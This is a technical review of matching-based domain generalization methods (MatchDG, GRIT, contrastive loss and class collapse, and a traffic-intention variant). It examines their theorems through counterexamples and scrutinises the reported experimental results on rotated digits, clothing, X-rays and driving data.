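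In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, x1 = x_c + α_d and x2 = α_d, where the offset α_d is 1 in the first training domain, 2 in the second and 0 in the test domain. Two inputs with the same x_c, one from each training domain, form a perfect match. Their distance is 0 in x_c and 1 in x1, so the penalty favors x_c.

Now make the offset random, so that it falls between 0.9 and 1.1 in the first domain and between 1.9 and 2.1 in the second. The theorem's condition holds, but consider the representation

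Φ(x) = x1 − max(x2, 0.9).

Since x2 is never below 0.9 in training, Φ equals x_c on every training input. Its penalty is zero, and a threshold at 0 classifies the training data perfectly. In the test domain, x2 is 0 and Φ equals x_c − 0.9, so the same threshold classifies all positive examples with x_c below 0.9 as negative. If the test values of x_c are spread evenly between −2 and 2, as before, accuracy is 77.5%.

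So the constraint establishes less than the second step claims. All training images of one object receive the same representation, but images from conditions outside the training range may receive any representation. The same limit applies to the test in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), which takes an output that varies within a pair to show that the model has learned a spurious dependency. That inference is sound if the pair shares its causes. But equal outputs don't rule out a spurious dependency, because the representation above gives equal outputs for every training pair and still depends on the offset.

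Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that regularizing the size of the model prevents such solutions in practice. As the number of training angles grows, it may be simpler for a network to learn one transformation based on X_C than a separate correction for each angle. This argument is plausible against memorizing separate corrections, but less convincing against a network that estimates a digit's angle and rotates it back, which is also a single transformation and may work only within the training range. The results on rotated digits don't distinguish these possibilities. Mahajan and colleagues report in their conference slides that accuracy with perfect matches at the unseen extreme angles falls from 96.0% with five training angles to 89.7% with three.

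A stronger guarantee is possible if the classifier is restricted. Bai and colleagues study linear classifiers on a fixed feature extractor. In the two-dimensional example with fixed offsets, matched inputs differ by the vector (1, 1), because x1 and x2 both increase by 1 from the first domain to the second. A linear score w1·x1 + w2·x2 gives them the same value only if w2 = −w1. A single matched pair is therefore enough to select x1 − x2, up to scale, and this choice remains correct at any offset. A flexible network can give both inputs the same score in any number of matched pairs from the two training domains and still fail at other offsets.

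Bai and colleagues make this precise by dividing the feature space into a stable subspace, in which the features have the same relation to the label everywhere, and an unstable complement. They bound the loss in a new domain by the sum of

- the loss in training,
- the change in loss caused by a different distribution of the stable features, and
- the size of the shift in the unstable directions, multiplied by the classifier's sensitivity to those directions.

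If the sensitivity is zero, the last term is zero no matter how large the shift is. But this approach assumes that such a linear subspace exists in pretrained features, which is a strong assumption for something like rotation.

### Does a suitable λ exist?

The last step of the proof replaces the constraint with a penalty. This is standard for convex problems if suitable multipliers exist, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends penalties for satisfying constraints approximately, and notes that properties such as optimality may no longer hold in non-convex problems.

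*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example of how the equivalence can fail. The problem is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies strictly between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, where sin x = ε. The penalized version minimizes cos x + c·sin x, which is concave, so its minimum lies at one end of the interval. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. For c above 1 it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint with slack but gives a worse objective value than arcsin ε. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c gives arcsin ε.

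The matching constraint is different because it requires the distance to equal its smallest possible value. If ε is 0 in the example, the solution is x = 0, and every c above 1 gives this solution. Ramirez and colleagues also exempt classical methods that penalize constraint violations, and the distance between matched inputs is such a violation. Their objection becomes relevant if the learner allows some positive distance, as it must when the matches are only approximate.

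How the penalty measures distance also affects whether a finite λ enforces the constraint exactly. Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and the constraint is w = 0. The penalty λ|w| puts the minimum at exactly 0 once λ reaches 2, whereas λw² puts it at 1/(1 + λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. Similarly, in the bound that Bai and colleagues derive for squared penalties, the part due to leftover sensitivity to unstable directions shrinks in proportion to 1/λ. If the pairs are noisy, another part of the bound grows with λ, because the penalty then also suppresses stable features that happen to differ between the two members of a pair.

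Under the theorem's assumptions, though, the choice of λ hardly matters. The label noise is independent of everything else in the model, so if X_C can be computed from the input, the best prediction from the whole image is E[Y | X_C], and also knowing the camera angle does not improve it. This classifier minimizes the prediction loss and, with a suitable Φ, has zero penalty, so it minimizes the objective for every λ, including λ = 0, which is ordinary ERM.

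The second part of the theorem is thus true of ERM too, so it cannot by itself explain why matching would do better. With λ = 0, any representation that supports the best training predictions will do, but with λ above 0, every exact minimizer must also give matched inputs the same representation. In the two-dimensional example, this rules out x1, which prediction alone allows. Mahajan and colleagues are suitably cautious in their slides, writing that the correct solutions are "contained in the set of solutions" to the objective.

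Training can't be expected to reach an exact minimum, and a small penalty is weaker evidence than it seems. If h is free to adapt, the network can divide Φ by 1,000 and have h multiply by 1,000, which reduces the penalty by a factor of 1,000 without changing the predictions. A representation based on x1 can therefore come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Mahajan and colleagues prevent this by applying the penalty to the logits. Shrinking the logits makes predictions less confident, which raises the cross-entropy on examples that the network classifies correctly.

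The value of λ matters much more when a domain-dependent feature improves predictions in training. This happens in the coloured digits, where the label affects the colour, so the data don't follow the graph of Mahajan and colleagues. Enforcing invariance to colour then lowers training accuracy, and λ determines by how much.

Bai and colleagues compared a penalty with an exact constraint in this setting. They gave the learner 256 pairs, each showing one training digit in both colours, and fitted linear classifiers to fixed features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Their method, GRIT, finds the main directions in which the features of paired images differ and removes them before fitting the classifier. They ran the same comparison on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, using 240 pairs, each showing one bird on both backgrounds.

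| Method | Coloured digits, test accuracy | Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| ERM with a penalty on pair differences | 57.2% | 66.8% |
| ERM after removing directions (GRIT) | 67.9% | 70.1% |

GRIT had a higher mean accuracy than the penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons across eight training objectives and both datasets. This suggests that a soft penalty can leave much of the spurious feature in place. Exactness may not explain the whole gap, since GRIT also ignores small differences within pairs that the penalty would suppress.

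λ could also change during training. Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that raise the weight on a constraint while the model violates it and lower the weight on an inequality constraint when there is slack. The distance between matched inputs is never negative, so under such a rule λ could rise but never fall. A network that can't bring the distance to zero while classifying well might then learn a constant representation, which always satisfies the constraint.

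### Which inputs have a match

The theorem assumes the matches are given, but some inputs may not have one. In the two-dimensional example, the ranges of x_c in the two training domains overlap only between 1 and 2 for positive examples and between −2 and −1 for negative ones. Half of the examples in each class and domain therefore have no possible match, including all those with x_c between −1 and 1, the region around the correct decision threshold.

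This gap does not harm a linear representation, because one matched pair determines the representation everywhere. But a flexible network could use x1 − x2 where matches exist and the rule "predict 1 if x1 exceeds 1.5" elsewhere. It would classify the training data perfectly and incur no penalty. In the test domain, where x1 equals x_c, it would misclassify every positive example with x_c below 1, and these are a quarter of all test examples. More data from the same two domains would not help, because the missing matches lie outside the range the domains share.

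The matched inputs must also differ in every feature that the classifier should ignore. If a digit keeps the same ink colour in all its photographs, a representation that includes ink colour satisfies the constraint. Including ink colour does no harm in the causal model as long as Φ also captures the shape, since ink does not affect the label. But if ink colour predicts the label as well as shape does in training, the objective does not favour shape over ink colour.

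Bai and colleagues tested the need for variety in the pairs on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object are both correlated with the type of car. They kept the total at 256 pairs and varied what changed within a pair. With the penalty on pair differences, worst-group accuracy was 52.9% when only the background changed, 42.6% when only the second object changed, and 68.3% when half the pairs changed each one. ERM without pairs reached 20.4%.

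Pairs of one type could even make the other problem worse. When only the second object's relation to the label changed at test time, ERM scored 76.0%, but adding the penalty with background pairs lowered this to 65.1%. Presumably the classifier lost one shortcut and relied more on the other. Bai and colleagues also prove that if a linear classifier remains at all sensitive to an unstable direction, a large enough shift can bring its probability of error arbitrarily close to 1, even when the stable features and labels are distributed as in training.

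## Learning the matching function with a contrastive loss

Most datasets don't record which inputs share an object. One substitute is to pair each input with a random member of its class from another domain. Their causal features may then be quite far apart, in which case the matching penalty also discourages Φ from recording those features. Mahajan and colleagues therefore propose MatchDG, which learns the matching function Ω from the data. It assumes that inputs of the same class have more similar causal features than inputs of different classes.

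### The loss

MatchDG trains Φ with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of positive pairs together relative to those of negative pairs. Positive pairs have the same label and come from different domains. Negative pairs have different labels. For a positive pair (x_j, x_k), the loss is

l(x_j, x_k) = −log [ exp(s_jk/τ) / ( exp(s_jk/τ) + Σ_{i: y_i ≠ y_j} exp(s_ji/τ) ) ].

Here s_jk is the cosine similarity of Φ(x_j) and Φ(x_k), their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1. The sum runs over all inputs in the batch whose label differs from that of x_j, and the temperature τ is a positive constant.

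Suppose τ is 0.5, and a 7 photographed at 30° has similarity 0.8 with a 7 at 45°, 0.2 with a 1 and 0 with an 8. The exponentials are e^1.6 ≈ 4.95, e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 and e^0 = 1. The fraction is 4.95/7.44 ≈ 0.67, so the loss is about 0.41. If the similarity of the two 7s rose to 1, the loss would fall to 0.29.

The temperature τ controls how much the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives. Each negative is pushed away in proportion to the exponential of its similarity divided by τ, so at τ = 0.5 the 1 receives 60% of the push and the 8 receives 40%. At τ = 0.05, the value that Mahajan and colleagues use, the 1 receives 98%. The loss is then below 0.00001, because the positive similarity exceeds both negative similarities by many times τ.

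### The algorithm

MatchDG stores its matches in a table. For each class, the domain with the most examples of that class is the base domain. Each base-domain input gets a row, which also holds one input of the same class from each other domain. If one class has 100, 80 and 50 examples in three domains and another has 40, 60 and 30, the table has 100 + 60 = 160 rows and three columns. Choosing the largest domain as the base avoids losing examples when class sizes differ between domains.

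The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Fill the table with random matches from the same class.
2. Train Φ on the contrastive loss for t epochs, or passes through the data. Each batch consists of B rows. Inputs in the same row are positives for one another, and inputs of other classes anywhere in the batch are negatives.
3. For each base-domain input, find the nearest input of the same class in every other domain, using the Euclidean distance between representations. Put these inputs in its row.
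4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training stops, then compute the matches a final time.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the classification loss plus λ times the distance between matched inputs.

Steps 1 to 4 are the first phase, and step 5 is the second. In the separate implementation documented in MarrLab's *Trainer MatchDG*, the user chooses t.

With five training angles and B = 64, a batch of rotated digits contains 320 images. If the ten digits are equally common, each image has four positives and about 288 negatives. Its loss excludes the other 27 or so images of the same digit.

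Re-matching is meant to improve the pairs gradually. The first random partner of a crossed seven may well be uncrossed. Once Φ begins to reflect stroke shape, the nearest seven at another angle is more likely to be crossed, so the next round of training starts with a better pair. Mahajan and colleagues found that re-matching more than doubled the share of true matches on rotated digits and clothing, compared with keeping the initial random pairs.

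Nearest-neighbour matching can leave some inputs out of the table, because several base-domain inputs may be matched to the same partner. Even if 200 sevens were each matched at random to one of 200 partners, about 73 of the partners would remain unmatched. Each batch in the second phase therefore has two parts. Rows from the table contribute both the classification loss and the matching penalty, while a random sample from all training domains contributes only the classification loss.

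### Why the classifier starts from scratch

Earlier methods added a class-based contrastive loss to the classification loss and minimized both together. Mahajan and colleagues separate them into two phases because the classification loss could interfere with learning an invariant representation, for example when one domain has many more examples than the others. They report that this finds more true matches than minimizing both losses together. However, the one-phase network in their comparison used random matches throughout, so the advantage may come from updating the matches during training rather than from separating the losses.

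The network that finds the matches can also be larger than the final classifier, which is a practical advantage. For PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Mahajan and colleagues learned the matches with the 50-layer ResNet-50, then used them to train smaller classifiers as well, including the 18-layer ResNet-18.

Only the matches pass to the second phase, so the new network inherits the errors in them but not the features of the old network.

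### Collapse within a class

Inputs of the same class are never negatives, so the loss doesn't push apart the representations of two objects in the same class. The loss is lowest when all inputs in a class have the same representation. Suppose there are m equally common classes and every representation is scaled to length 1, which doesn't affect cosine similarity.

- The loss falls as positive similarities rise, and these cannot exceed 1.
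- The loss also falls as negative similarities fall, but there is a limit to their average. The sum of the similarities over all pairs, counting each input with itself, is the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, so it cannot be negative. Since same-class pairs contribute at most 1 each, the average similarity between classes is at least −1/(m − 1).
- The average reaches this limit only if every same-class pair has similarity 1.
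- The loss is a convex function of the similarities. For given averages, it is therefore lowest when all positive similarities are equal and all negative ones are equal.

An arrangement with one point per class, and similarity −1/(m − 1) between any two points, meets all these conditions. For the ten digits, the similarity between classes is −1/9, and the arrangement requires at least nine dimensions and a network flexible enough to map every training image to its class's point. The argument holds whichever same-class inputs are matched, so re-matching does not remove the problem.

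At this minimum, a seven at 30° has the same cosine similarity to every seven at 45°. Any remaining differences in Euclidean distance come from vector lengths, which don't affect the loss. If there are 200 sevens at each angle, an arbitrary choice has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the true counterpart. The second phase is then no better than training with random matches.

This is called class collapse. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, credit Graf and co-authors (2021) with proving it for the usual supervised contrastive loss. That loss includes the other members of the class in the denominator, which pushes them apart somewhat, but it still reaches its minimum when all members of a class map to the same point. Lee and colleagues also note that ordinary supervised training can produce the same result,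 known as neural collapse. Class collapse weakens the argument for keeping the classification loss out of the first phase, since the contrastive loss can erase differences within a class just as thoroughly.

### What networks learn before they collapse

A real network may stop well short of the minimum. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied which features survive training. In their example, the classes are cats and dogs, the subclasses are fluffy and not fluffy, and the background is irrelevant. They analyze a linear model with the spectral contrastive loss, which uses squares instead of logarithms:

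L = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

In the supervised version, x⁺ has the same class as x, and x⁻ can be any training input. Xue and colleagues prove that every minimizer of this loss gives all training inputs of a class the same representation. But some minimizers can still distinguish subclasses in new data when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples. Their weights respond to fluffiness but use the noise in the training examples to cancel that response. New examples have different noise, which doesn't cancel it, so a linear classifier can recover the subclass almost perfectly.

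If the subclass feature has mean zero, the minimizer with the smallest weights does not use it, and no linear classifier on the representation can predict the subclass better than chance. Xue and colleagues regard gradient descent's tendency to favor simple solutions as a major cause of the collapse seen in practice.

The existence of better minimizers does little to help MatchDG. The algorithm chooses partners among the training inputs, whose representations collapse at every minimum of the spectral loss.

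More encouragingly, Xue and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns some subclass features early in training, although their experiments show that it later unlearns them. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples and a three-dimensional representation, the four combinations of class and subclass were well separated on test data at epoch 45, but the subclasses within each class then merged.

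When the first phase stops may therefore matter a great deal. Mahajan and colleagues decide when to stop by measuring how often an input's true counterpart is among its ten nearest neighbours in a validation set from the training domains. They create the true pairs for this check by augmenting images. The check is a sensible protection against collapse, but it means that the first phase uses some known pairs, even if Φ is not trained on them.

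### When re-matching confirms a wrong feature

A representation can also keep differences within a class but order the inputs by the wrong feature. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the offset in x1 (1 in the first training domain and 2 in the second) hides the change in the distribution of x_c.

Random pairs of positive examples from the two domains differ on average by 0.67 in x1 and 1.08 in x_c, so pulling these pairs together favors x1 from the start. Suppose Φ has become x1 when the algorithm matches again. A positive example with x_c = 1.5 in the first domain has x1 = 2.5. Its nearest partner in the second domain also has x1 = 2.5, but its x_c is 0.5. With enough data, the two examples in every match have almost the same x1 but differ by about 1 in x_c.

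The new matches make x1 look like a perfect invariant feature. In the second phase, a representation based on x1 incurs almost no penalty, while one based on the causal feature incurs a penalty for every pair. This is worse than collapse, which leaves the matches random, because x1 still incurs some penalty under random matches.

Mahajan and colleagues note that this example violates their assumption about same-class inputs, and they describe a variation that satisfies it. They move every x_c a further κ > 1.5 away from zero and change the training offsets to κ + 1 and κ + 2. Inputs of different classes from different domains are then more than 3 apart in x_c, and inputs of the same class are less than 3 apart. But within each class, x1 still has the same distribution in both domains. If Φ becomes x1, re-matching again gives pairs that agree in x1 and differ by 1 in x_c. So satisfying the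 assumption about causal features doesn't ensure that Φ uses them.

A spurious feature could also gain the upper hand in the coloured digits, where colour agrees with the training labels more often than shape does (80% and 90% of the time, against 75%). Consider pairs with one image from each training domain:

| Shared feature | Pairs with the same label | Pairs with different labels |
|---|---|---|
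| Colour | 74% | 26% |
| Shape group (0–4 or 5–9) | 62.5% | 37.5% |

Colour distinguishes positives from negatives better than shape does, and it is easier to compute. If colour comes to dominate Φ, the nearest input of the same class will nearly always have the same colour. The share of positives with matching colours then rises from 74% towards 100%, while the share with matching shape groups stays at 62.5%. This makes colour even more useful for distinguishing positives from negatives in the next round of training.

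Xue and colleagues analyze *feature suppression*, a related failure in which easy but irrelevant features prevent the network from learning harder, relevant ones. They study contrastive learning without labels, where the positives are augmented copies of one input. They prove that the loss minimizer with the smallest weights has this problem if the representation has too few dimensions, or if augmentation preserves the irrelevant features better than the relevant ones. Random same-class matches in the coloured digits resemble such augmentations because they preserve colour better than shape. However, the theorem doesn't cover MatchDG, because MatchDG uses labels to choose its pairs.

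The contrastive loss can be low despite this failure, because matched inputs are close together in Φ whether they share shape or colour. Detecting the failure requires at least a few known pairs that differ in the spurious feature.

### Remedies

The best-supported remedy for class collapse is to add a self-supervised loss, which treats copies of the same input as positives and includes other members of its class among the negatives. Xue and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, among the minimizers of the combined loss, the one with the smallest weights can avoid both class collapse and feature suppression. They cite experiments by Islam and co-authors (2021) and Chen and co-authors (2022) in which representations learned with combined losses transferred better to new tasks.

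Lee and colleagues work out what the best representation looks like for a more common form of the loss. They give the supervised part weight 1 − α and the self-supervised part weight α. With m classes of n inputs each and at least mn − 1 dimensions, all minimizers belong to one family, described by a single number between 0 and 1. We can call this number ρ. Two different inputs of the same class have similarity

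1 − ρ² · mn/(mn − 1).

Each class is a single point at ρ = 0, and all inputs are equally far apart at ρ = 1. With two classes of two inputs and ρ = 0.5, the similarity is 0.67 within a class and −0.83 between classes.

Substituting these similarities into the loss gives the smallest weight α that prevents collapse. This minimum depends heavily on the temperature τ. For ten classes of 200 inputs, with one view of each input, α must exceed about 0.55 at τ = 0.5 but only about 0.005 at τ = 0.05. Lee and colleagues report that choosing these settings to balance the variance within and between classes improved transfer to new tasks.

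Preventing collapse is not enough for matching, however. In the family that Lee and colleagues describe, all pairs of inputs from the same class are equally similar. A seven at 30° is no closer to its true counterpart at 45° than to any other seven, unless the pair is already known and treated as two copies of one input. A useful ordering within the class must have another source, such as the tendency of networks to give similar images similar representations before training reaches the minimum.

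Other remedies change which inputs the loss pulls together or pushes apart. Lee and colleagues describe a method by Feng and co-authors (2022) that uses only the k nearest neighbours within a class as positives. This resembles re-matching in MatchDG and likewise depends on the nearest neighbours being the right ones. Chen and co-authors added a loss whose negatives all come from the same class. They showed that spread-out classes can then have a lower total loss than collapsed ones, but only for two or three classes. Lee and colleagues show that when this loss is used alone, one of its minimizers places inputs of the same class further apart than inputs of different classes.

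Xue and colleagues recommend higher-dimensional representations and better augmentation to counter feature suppression. Randomly recolouring the digits, for example, would remove the advantage of colour, but this requires knowing in advance that colour is spurious. These results concern subclasses and transfer to new tasks, for which it is enough to preserve information about differences within a class. They do not show that the remedies improve matches across domains, which also requires the representation to give causal differences more weight than other differences.

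### When the unobserved object is a driver

*Causal-based Time Series Domain Generalization for Vehicle Intention Prediction* (Hu, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2021) adapts MatchDG to traffic. The model takes one second of movement, recorded at ten time steps, from two cars whose paths cross, and predicts whether a car will pass first or yield. A domain is a driving region with its own road layout, speed limit and traffic rules. Three of the domains come from a roundabout in the United States and one from a merging road in China.

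In their causal graph, the unobserved object O is the driver, including traits such as aggressiveness and willingness to obey traffic rules. The event E is observed and includes the initial state of the two cars and the length of their interaction. The causal features X_C depend on the driver and the event, while the other features depend on the domain D and the event. The invariance condition becomes X_C ⊥ D | {E, O}.

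Suppose an aggressive driver meets a cautious one at two different junctions, with the same right of way and the same starting positions and speeds. The road layout affects when they notice each other and how their speeds change, but the aggressive driver goes first both times. These encounters would be a perfect match. Real traffic data rarely contain such pairs, so Hu and colleagues start from random matches within a class and use the same contrastive loss as MatchDG, also with τ = 0.05.

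The main change is in the representation. A variational recurrent neural network first converts the trajectory into hidden variables z_t, one for each time step. At each step, an encoder q infers z_t from the movement so far, and a decoder p reconstructs the current positions x_t from it. A recurrent state carries information from one step to the next. The training objective for this part is

E_q Σ_t [ log p(x_t | z_≤t, x_<t) − KL( q(z_t | x_≤t, z_<t) ‖ p(z_t | x_<t, z_<t) ) ].

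The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the encoder for departing from the model's prediction made without x_t. The whole expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the trajectory, so training should maximize it. Hu and colleagues add it to a loss that they minimize, which is presumably a slip in the notation.

Another function, φ, maps the hidden variables to the features used for matching. Up to a chosen epoch, Hu and colleagues minimize the contrastive loss and train the recurrent model together, updating the matches as they go. After that, they train on the classification loss, the recurrent objective and the matching penalty, with weights of 1, 0.0001 and 1. They keep the same network for this second phase, whereas MatchDG starts a new one. In their tests, removing the recurrent objective lowered average accuracy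 by about five percentage points, and replacing the learned matches with random ones lowered it by about three.

Reconstruction might help prevent collapse, because hidden variables that are the same for every yielding car cannot reproduce the cars' different trajectories. But the contrastive loss acts on φ, which can discard those differences. The output of φ has only two dimensions, one for each class, so it can represent little of how drivers differ.

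Reconstruction doesn't remove the influence of the domain either. Hu and colleagues argue that the hidden variables Z are domain-invariant because Z ⊥ D | X in their graph, but this condition holds for anything computed from the trajectory alone, including an estimate of the local speed limit. Training the network to reconstruct the cars' movements favors retaining such information, because speed limits and road layout affect how the cars move.

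## How well learned matches work in experiments

Mahajan and colleagues measured how well MatchDG finds true matches and how well the resulting classifier works in an unseen domain. They reported results in a first version of their work in 2020 and in the published version of 2021. Some results differ considerably between the versions, partly because the settings changed. For example, they lowered the temperature τ from 0.5 to 0.05.

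### What each measure can show

Counting true matches requires data in which the true pairs are known, such as digits or clothing images rotated by computer. Mahajan and colleagues used three measures:

- Overlap is the percentage of true pairs that the algorithm also chose.
- Top-10 overlap is the percentage of true pairs in which the partner is among the ten nearest inputs.
- Mean rank is the average position of the true partner when the candidates are sorted by distance, so lower is better.

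High overlap means that two images of one object usually lie closer together in Φ than images of different objects in the same class. Φ must therefore retain information about the object, but that information need not be causal. For example, two rotated copies of a digit share the same smudges, so a representation that recorded only smudges could match them perfectly. The measures also cover only the training angles, so they don't test how Φ represents objects at a new angle.

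A representation can be good even when overlap is low. One that contained only the probability of each digit would be ideal for classification, but it would be nearly identical for any two clear sevens.

Users care about accuracy in an unseen domain, but it is indirect evidence of whether Φ captures X_C. A classifier that relies on a spurious feature can score well if that feature also predicts the label in the test domain. Φ may also capture X_C at every training angle and still fail at 90°.

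### How many matches are true

With 2,000 digits per angle, each image has about 200 candidates of its own class at any other angle, so random matching finds the true partner 0.5% of the time. For clothing, with 10,000 images per angle, the figure is 0.1%. The published overlaps after the first phase, with five training angles, are much higher:

| Features used for matching | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
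| ERM | 15.8% | 2.1% |
| MatchDG, keeping the initial random pairs | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| MatchDG | 28.9% | 17.9% |

MatchDG placed the true partner among the ten nearest candidates for 64% of the digit pairs and 43% of the clothing pairs. The true partner's mean rank was about 19 for digits and 89 for clothing.

On digits, the contrastive loss found fewer true partners than an ordinary classifier (ERM) when the matches stayed fixed during training. The advantage over ERM came from updating the matches.

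The comparison probably favours MatchDG somewhat. Its representation had 512 dimensions in the first version, whereas the ERM features came from the network's last layer. If that is the layer of class scores, it has only ten dimensions and little room to represent differences within a class. Mahajan and colleagues also used top-10 overlap on validation images to decide when to stop MatchDG's first phase, but used classification accuracy to decide when to stop ERM.

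MatchDG lost many of the true pairs even when it started from them. In the first version, it began with perfect matches on digits and ended with an overlap of 37.5%. On clothing, the published figure for the same test is 56.2%. One would expect partial class collapse to cause some loss of true pairs.

Overlap also depends on the number of candidates, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. When Mahajan and colleagues reduced the clothing data to 2,000 images per angle, overlap rose to 61.5% according to the first version of their paper and 38.5% according to the published version. Both versions give the same standard deviation for this result and the same figures for the other methods listed with it, so one of the percentages may be an error.

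### Overlap and accuracy can move in opposite directions

The first version also reports how well each trained classifier's features identify true partners. The table shows this alongside accuracy at 0° and 90° for classifiers trained on the five angles from 15° to 75°.

| Training method | Digits, overlap | Digits, accuracy | Clothing, overlap | Clothing, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.4% | 96.5% | 2.8% | 78.5% |
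| Random matches | 2.4% | 97.5% | 1.2% | 80.5% |
| MatchDG | 18.4% | 97.5% | 3.1% | 83.5% |
| Perfect matches | 98.7% | 98.5% | 11.5% | 85.1% |

Training with random matches removed most of the information about individual objects that ERM had kept, yet accuracy rose. Pulling random sevens together reduces all differences between sevens, including those due to the angle, and a classifier doesn't need the other differences to recognize a seven.

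The same thing happened within MatchDG. On clothing, its first-phase features had an overlap of 24.9%, while the final classifier's features had 3.1%. The second phase depends on good matches for its training pairs, but it doesn't have to preserve the information that produced them.

### Accuracy at unseen angles

Matching helped most when there were few training angles. In the published results for clothing images with two training angles, 30° and 45°, ERM correctly classified 26.1% of the images at 0° and 90°, MatchDG 33.0%, and perfect matches 41.8%. Guessing would give 10%. Learned matches therefore gave a little under half the improvement over ERM that perfect matches did.

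Even with every match correct, the classifier was wrong on more than half of the images. Theorem 1 does not rule this out, since it excludes domains that rotate every image by exactly the same angle. The result suggests that better matches alone would not be enough to extrapolate to 90°.

The first version reported a larger benefit in this test, with 21.9% for ERM, 36.6% for MatchDG and 42.0% for perfect matches. MatchDG's lead over ERM fell from about 15 percentage points to 7 between versions, while the result for perfect matches hardly changed.

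The digit results in the first version had another weakness. The test images were rotated copies of the same digits that the network saw in training. Mahajan and colleagues repeated the experiment with new digits:

| Training angles | ERM | Random matches | MatchDG | Perfect matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 94.1% | 95.5% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 79.9% | 82.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% |
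| 30°, 45° | 64.1% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 83.4% |

Learning the matches added more than ten points over choosing them at random when there were two angles, but brought no benefit when there were five. These figures are averages of three runs. The standard deviations in the bottom row are about two points, so the difference there is unlikely to be due to random variation between training runs.

### What a true match is worth

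MatchDG and ERM differ in more than their share of true matches, so comparing them doesn't show that true matches cause the improvement. Mahajan and colleagues therefore set that share directly, filled in the remaining matches at random, and trained the same classifier on each mixture, using all five training angles.

| Share of true matches | Digits, first version | Clothing, first version | Digits, published | Clothing, published |
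|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matches only | 97.5% | 80.5% | 93.4% | 77.0% |
| About 25% | 97.7% | 82.5% | 93.8% | 77.8% |
| About 50% | 97.7% | 83.1% | 94.0% | 78.0% |
| About 75% | 98.2% | 83.9% | 94.7% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 98.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% | 81.6% |

Accuracy never falls as the share of true matches rises, which is good evidence that match quality matters. It is less certain how much a partial improvement helps. On clothing, replacing all random matches with true ones adds 4.6 points in both versions. Replacing the first quarter adds 2.0 of those points in the first version but only 0.8 in the published one, where replacing the last quarter adds the most.

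Mahajan and colleagues note that the result for 25% true matches roughly predicts the accuracy of MatchDG, which had about that share. On clothing in the first version, MatchDG scored 83.5% against a predicted 82.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. If the difference is real, MatchDG's false matches may have been better than random ones, since a wrong partner that is close in Φ can still be a similar shirt.

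### Chest X-rays

Nobody knows the true pairs for X-rays of different patients, so accuracy is the only measure here. Mahajan and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia using two of three X-ray collections (NIH, CheXpert and RSNA) and tested them on the third. Each collection supplied 800 training, 200 validation and 400 test images, with equal numbers of patients with and without pneumonia.

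They also added a spurious feature. In the training sources, they moved every image without pneumonia down by a fixed distance, three times as far for NIH as for RSNA. They left the test images in place. A network could therefore do well in training by checking the height of the lungs in the picture, but this would not help in the test.

MatchDG beat ERM on only one of the three target sources. MDGHybrid did better. It keeps the penalty on learned matches and adds a second one on pairs made by augmenting a single image.

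This may be because the data were designed so that all training images without pneumonia are shifted downwards, whatever their source. Matching two of these images penalises features that depend on the exact size of the shift, but not features that only indicate whether an image is shifted. By contrast, a randomly cropped copy of an X-ray can show the lungs at a different height from the original, so if the network relies on height, the two representations differ and the penalty rises.

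With 400 test images, the standard error of an accuracy is up to 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between methods on these data are weak evidence that one method is better.

### Drivers at unfamiliar junctions

Hu and colleagues tested their driving model on a more natural change of domain. They selected 1,354 interactions between two cars at three parts of an American roundabout, and 138 at a merging road in China. The speed limit is 25 mph at the roundabout and 50 mph at the merge, and the roads meet at different angles and under different rules. Hu and colleagues balanced the two outcomes, passing and yielding, in each domain, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

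They trained each model three times and chose its settings using only data from the training regions. Their model averaged 93.91% when the test region was an unseen part of the roundabout, compared with 90.54% for ERM. At the Chinese merge, it averaged 82.97%, compared with 72.95% for ERM.

Almost all of the model's advantage over ERM at the roundabout came from one test region, where the model scored 86.03% and ERM scored 75.97%. In the other two regions, both scored above 96%, and ERM was slightly ahead in one.

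Another competitor beat ERM at each location. The class-conditional version of DANN averaged 91.75% at the roundabout, 2.2 percentage points below the model. A generative adversarial network designed to predict behaviour averaged 78.82% at the merge, 4.2 points below the model.

The second lead has to be compared with the size of the test set. With 138 cases and an accuracy of 83%, the standard error is

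√(0.83 × 0.17 / 138) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 points. The lead of 4.2 points corresponds to about six trajectories. Its own standard error depends on how often the two models disagree, because both classify the same cases. If they gave different answers on 20% of them, it would be about 3.8 points. So the lead over the best baseline is compatible with chance, while the ten-point lead over ERM is harder to explain that way.

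The merge average covers four combinations of training regions, with three runs of each, but every run was tested on the same 138 trajectories. Repeating the training reduces the noise from random initialization but does not make the test set more representative. When the models learned from all three roundabout regions, the lead over the best baseline was 0.49 points, which is less than one trajectory's share of the test set.

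These data contain no known pairs, so Hu and colleagues could not measure the overlap between learned and true matches. In two-dimensional plots of the representations, they found that training and test regions overlapped more when matches were learned than when they were random. The plots check for marginal invariance, which even the true X_C would lack if Chinese and American drivers differ in aggressiveness, as the causal graph allows.

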